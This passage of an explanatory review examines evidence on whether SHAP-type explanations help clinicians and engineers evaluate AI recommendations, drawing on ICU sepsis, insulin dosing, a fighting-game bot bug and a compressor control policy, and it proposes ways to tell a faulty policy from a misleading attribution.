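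The result provides little evidence about SHAP, because the explanation was calculated differently. It ranked readings by how close they were to the average for the patient's group. Suppose two groups have the same average heart rate but different average levels of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. A patient has exactly that heart rate and a lactate level near the second group's average. Only lactate determines which of the two groups the patient joins, but heart rate ranks first because it matches the average. Off-manifold SHAP would assign heart rate a value of zero for the choice between these groups. Several doctors commented that the listed features seemed physiologically implausible, and they may have been right to give those features little weight.

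The size of the shift also doesn't measure whether the prescriptions improved. An explanation that helped doctors accept good advice and reject bad advice might leave the average shift unchanged.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built an interactive display for the AI Clinician to study how doctors use its advice. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating real patient cases. Explanations made the clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it.

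Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and others followed at least part of it in every case. A third group accepted or overruled each recommendation as a whole. The rest decided which parts to follow, adjust or delay. For example, a clinician might accept the vasopressor dose but wait before giving the fluid. Counting agreements misses cases where the advice was only partly followed. Clinicians who consider each part separately would probably find an attribution for each drug more useful than one list for the combined recommendation.

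In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a system made no significant difference to clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

### Whether explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice

If explanations protect patients, they should matter most when the AI's advice is dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician prescribed doses for six simulated sepsis patients, saw AI advice with four kinds of explanation, and could then revise them. The physicians also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented the advice, which was a dangerous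 overdose or underdose for two of the six patients.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, which the paper's abstract gives as the share rejected. Every physician saw explanations, so the results can't show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without them.

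*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable data from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They also looked at the explanations about 25% more often, but this difference was not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

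The explanations could hardly have helped anyone tell safe advice from unsafe advice, because each patient's explanations were the same in both cases. A better test would use explanations generated from the system that gave the advice, and include a group that sees only the advice.

The physicians' ratings were again a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated a list of influential training examples lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any other explanation. They looked at the feature list least by this measure. However, the training examples contained more text, so the physicians may have looked at them longer because they took longer to read.

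### Shapley-type explanations for insulin doses

Doctors have tested explanations closer to SHAP on a neural network that recommends insulin doses based on hospital records. The network is not a reinforcement-learning policy. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explained it with an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with doses set by three specialists.

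| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The overall improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was significant, but the improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 when the explanation was added was not. The explanation always came after clinicians had seen the same cases twice, so practice may account for some of the gain. The overall improvement was clear only among the four junior clinicians.

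In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly shuffled the explanations so that features appeared with the wrong scores. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians paid attention to what the explanations contained. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so the drop doesn't by itself show that their doses got worse. Clinicians may have become less confident, which would be a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation.

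Presentation also affects whether clinicians accept advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), they accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result and SHAP values. A more persuasive explanation could also make people accept bad advice, so acceptance is a useful measure only if the advice is good.

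### How engineers found a bug in a game bot

The clearest practical success comes from NetEase's online fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Expert players follow a basic attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but NetEase's reinforcement-learning bots attacked twice before using the skill. Engineers usually deal with such behaviour by guessing the cause, changing something and testing again, which takes a long time because the bots train slowly.

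Xiong and colleagues instead recorded the bots' games and applied TabularSHAP, the method that did best on their masking tests. They began with a global plot of the features that led bots to use ShengLong. The top five were whether ShengLong was available, where the player was in a combination of moves, the player's hit points, whether another skill was available, and whether the opponent was on the ground. The plot matched the engineers' intuition, and they took it as a sign that the model was working normally overall, even though the bug was active the whole time.

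They then examined one game in which a bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong at step 12, and asked why it had not used ShengLong at step 11. A waterfall plot, which shows how each feature moves an output up or down from its average, pointed mainly to the feature recording whether the skill was available, which was 0 (unavailable).

The engineers found a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the software did not register that the bot was still on the ground, so it wrongly marked ShengLong as unavailable. Once they fixed this, the bots learned the expert combination.

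The investigation worked because the engineers asked about one anomalous action and specified what the bot should have done instead. The plot led them to a feature with a clear meaning, so they could compare its value with the actual situation in the game. They could then find the cause in the software and confirm it by fixing the fault and seeing the behaviour change, which is much stronger evidence than the plot itself. The same score on one of the unnamed features in *ReShap*'s *Ms. Pac-Man* tree would have given them little to investigate.

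The case is weaker evidence about the bot's neural network, because TabularSHAP explains a tree model that imitates the bot's actions. If the game stopped bots from choosing unavailable skills, the tree would learn this rule from the recordings even if the network ranked ShengLong highest at step 11. That would not have mattered here, because the availability reading was wrong either way.

Xiong and colleagues did not compare the investigation with one by engineers who had no SHAP values. Anyone who thought to check a log of the available skills would also have found the problem. SHAP narrowed the search, but how much time this saved is unknown.

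### Reading the policy of a compressed-air controller

In *Naraka*, engineers used attributions to investigate a known problem. Engineers can also use them to inspect a policy more generally before deploying it. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, inspected a policy for three compressors that supply air to a tool factory. The policy sets the compressors' output based on the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the current level of each compressor. Electricity costs, excess pressure and frequent switching reduce its reward.

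The researchers first measured the average size of the policy's gradients over 800 randomly generated states. They then used SHAP at three levels of detail:

- **The whole policy.** Bar charts show each reading's average absolute SHAP value over 120 states.
- **Patterns.** Scatter plots show how a reading's SHAP value changes with the reading itself.
- **Single decisions.** Waterfall plots explain nine states, combining low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high forecast demand.

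Pressure ranked first throughout, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. Low pressure and high expected demand increased the compressors' output, as an engineer would expect. Gradients and SHAP mostly agreed on the ranking. One exception was a version with three forecast values, where SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast and gradients ranked it below.

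Only the researchers judged whether these plots made sense. They did not ask plant operators to read the plots, and they did not report changing the controller because of them. In a simulation of one day's recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller, but that saving doesn't show whether the explanations were useful.

The low scores for the compressor levels may also come partly from the calculation, because Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for the sum of the commands to all compressors. Suppose a high level on compressor 1 makes the policy raise the command to compressor 2 by 0.3 and lower the command to compressor 3 by 0.3. The sum doesn't change, so the level gets no attribution even though it shifted work from compressor 3 to compressor 2. Separate SHAP values for each compressor's command would show this shift.

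The researchers also tested the policy directly by holding the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recording the policy's commands. Output rose smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three, which resembled the way an ordinary controller brings in extra machines. These curves show what the policy does in the tested states, so they don't depend on how SHAP fills in missing readings. They support the claims about pressure and demand, but they can't confirm that the compressor levels matter little, because the researchers didn't vary those levels.

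Remman and colleagues' study of a robot arm and Gjærum and colleagues' study of a docking ship rely on the researchers' own judgement of the attribution plots. Neither shows that an operator would make better decisions with the plots.

### Telling a bad policy from a bad attribution

Experts tend to like explanations that match their expectations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other health professionals discussed SHAP plots for a predictive model. One clinician approved of the top-ranked blood test because "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Others were more open to correction, including a senior doctor who said a plausible explanation would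 make them reconsider their own view.

A match with expert knowledge is strong evidence that a policy is sound only if faulty policies seldom produce one, and the global plot in *Naraka* shows that they can. If one policy in five has a fault, and the expected plot appears for 90% of sound policies and 70% of faulty ones, then seeing the expected plot lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 16%. An unexpected plot raises it to 43%, which justifies an investigation, although the policy is still more likely to be sound.

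A surprising plot may mean that the policy relies on the wrong reading, or that the attribution misdescribes a good policy. Bezold and colleagues used SHAP to explain a compressor policy after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 first, and they wrote that the plot "incorrectly identified" it as the most relevant reading. But the plot may have correctly described a bad policy, since a barely trained policy may really respond most to that reading.

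An engineer can find out which is at fault by changing the suspicious reading and running the policy itself. The other readings should keep their values from the state under study, and the suspicious reading should only take values that could occur alongside them. If the suspicious reading normally changes together with others, the engineer should also change them as a group.

| What happens to the policy's output | Likely meaning | Next step |
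|---|---|---|
| It changes as the plot suggests | The policy does respond to the reading | Run whole episodes to see whether this does harm |
| It changes only when related readings change too | The readings can stand in for one another | Treat them as a group |
| It hardly changes in either case | The attribution is misleading for this decision | Try other background data or another method |

The compressor study has a result well suited to this check. The fixed-speed compressor tended to have negative SHAP values when it was off, which the researchers found counterintuitive. They suggested that when demand is low, even this machine's minimum output would be too much, but they urged caution. If they are right, switching the compressor's input between on and off should affect the policy differently at low and high demand. Running the policy on all four combinations would test this.

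Experts should also check plots that match their expectations, especially if someone has adjusted the method to produce the match. He and colleagues asked three specialists to review the insulin explanations, then turned medical rules into penalties in the calculation:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\text{error in reproducing the network}(\alpha)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ contains the scores for single features and pairs, and each $\lambda_k$ sets the strength of one medical rule. The explanation's top ten included 80.6% of the factors the specialists chose, up from 58.6%. But the penalties changed only the explanation, not the network that recommends the doses.

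In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3 the day before, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation attributed a lower recommended dose to this combination. He and colleagues called this wrong because the combination should medically raise the dose, and the new penalties reversed the sign. However, medical knowledge doesn't show how the network actually responds. If the network really did lower the dose, the original explanation had revealed a dangerous fault that the corrected one would hide.

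The researchers could settle this by applying Kim and Park's interaction measure to the network's recommended dose, with the two changes as inputs. A negative value would support the original explanation and show that the network needs correcting.
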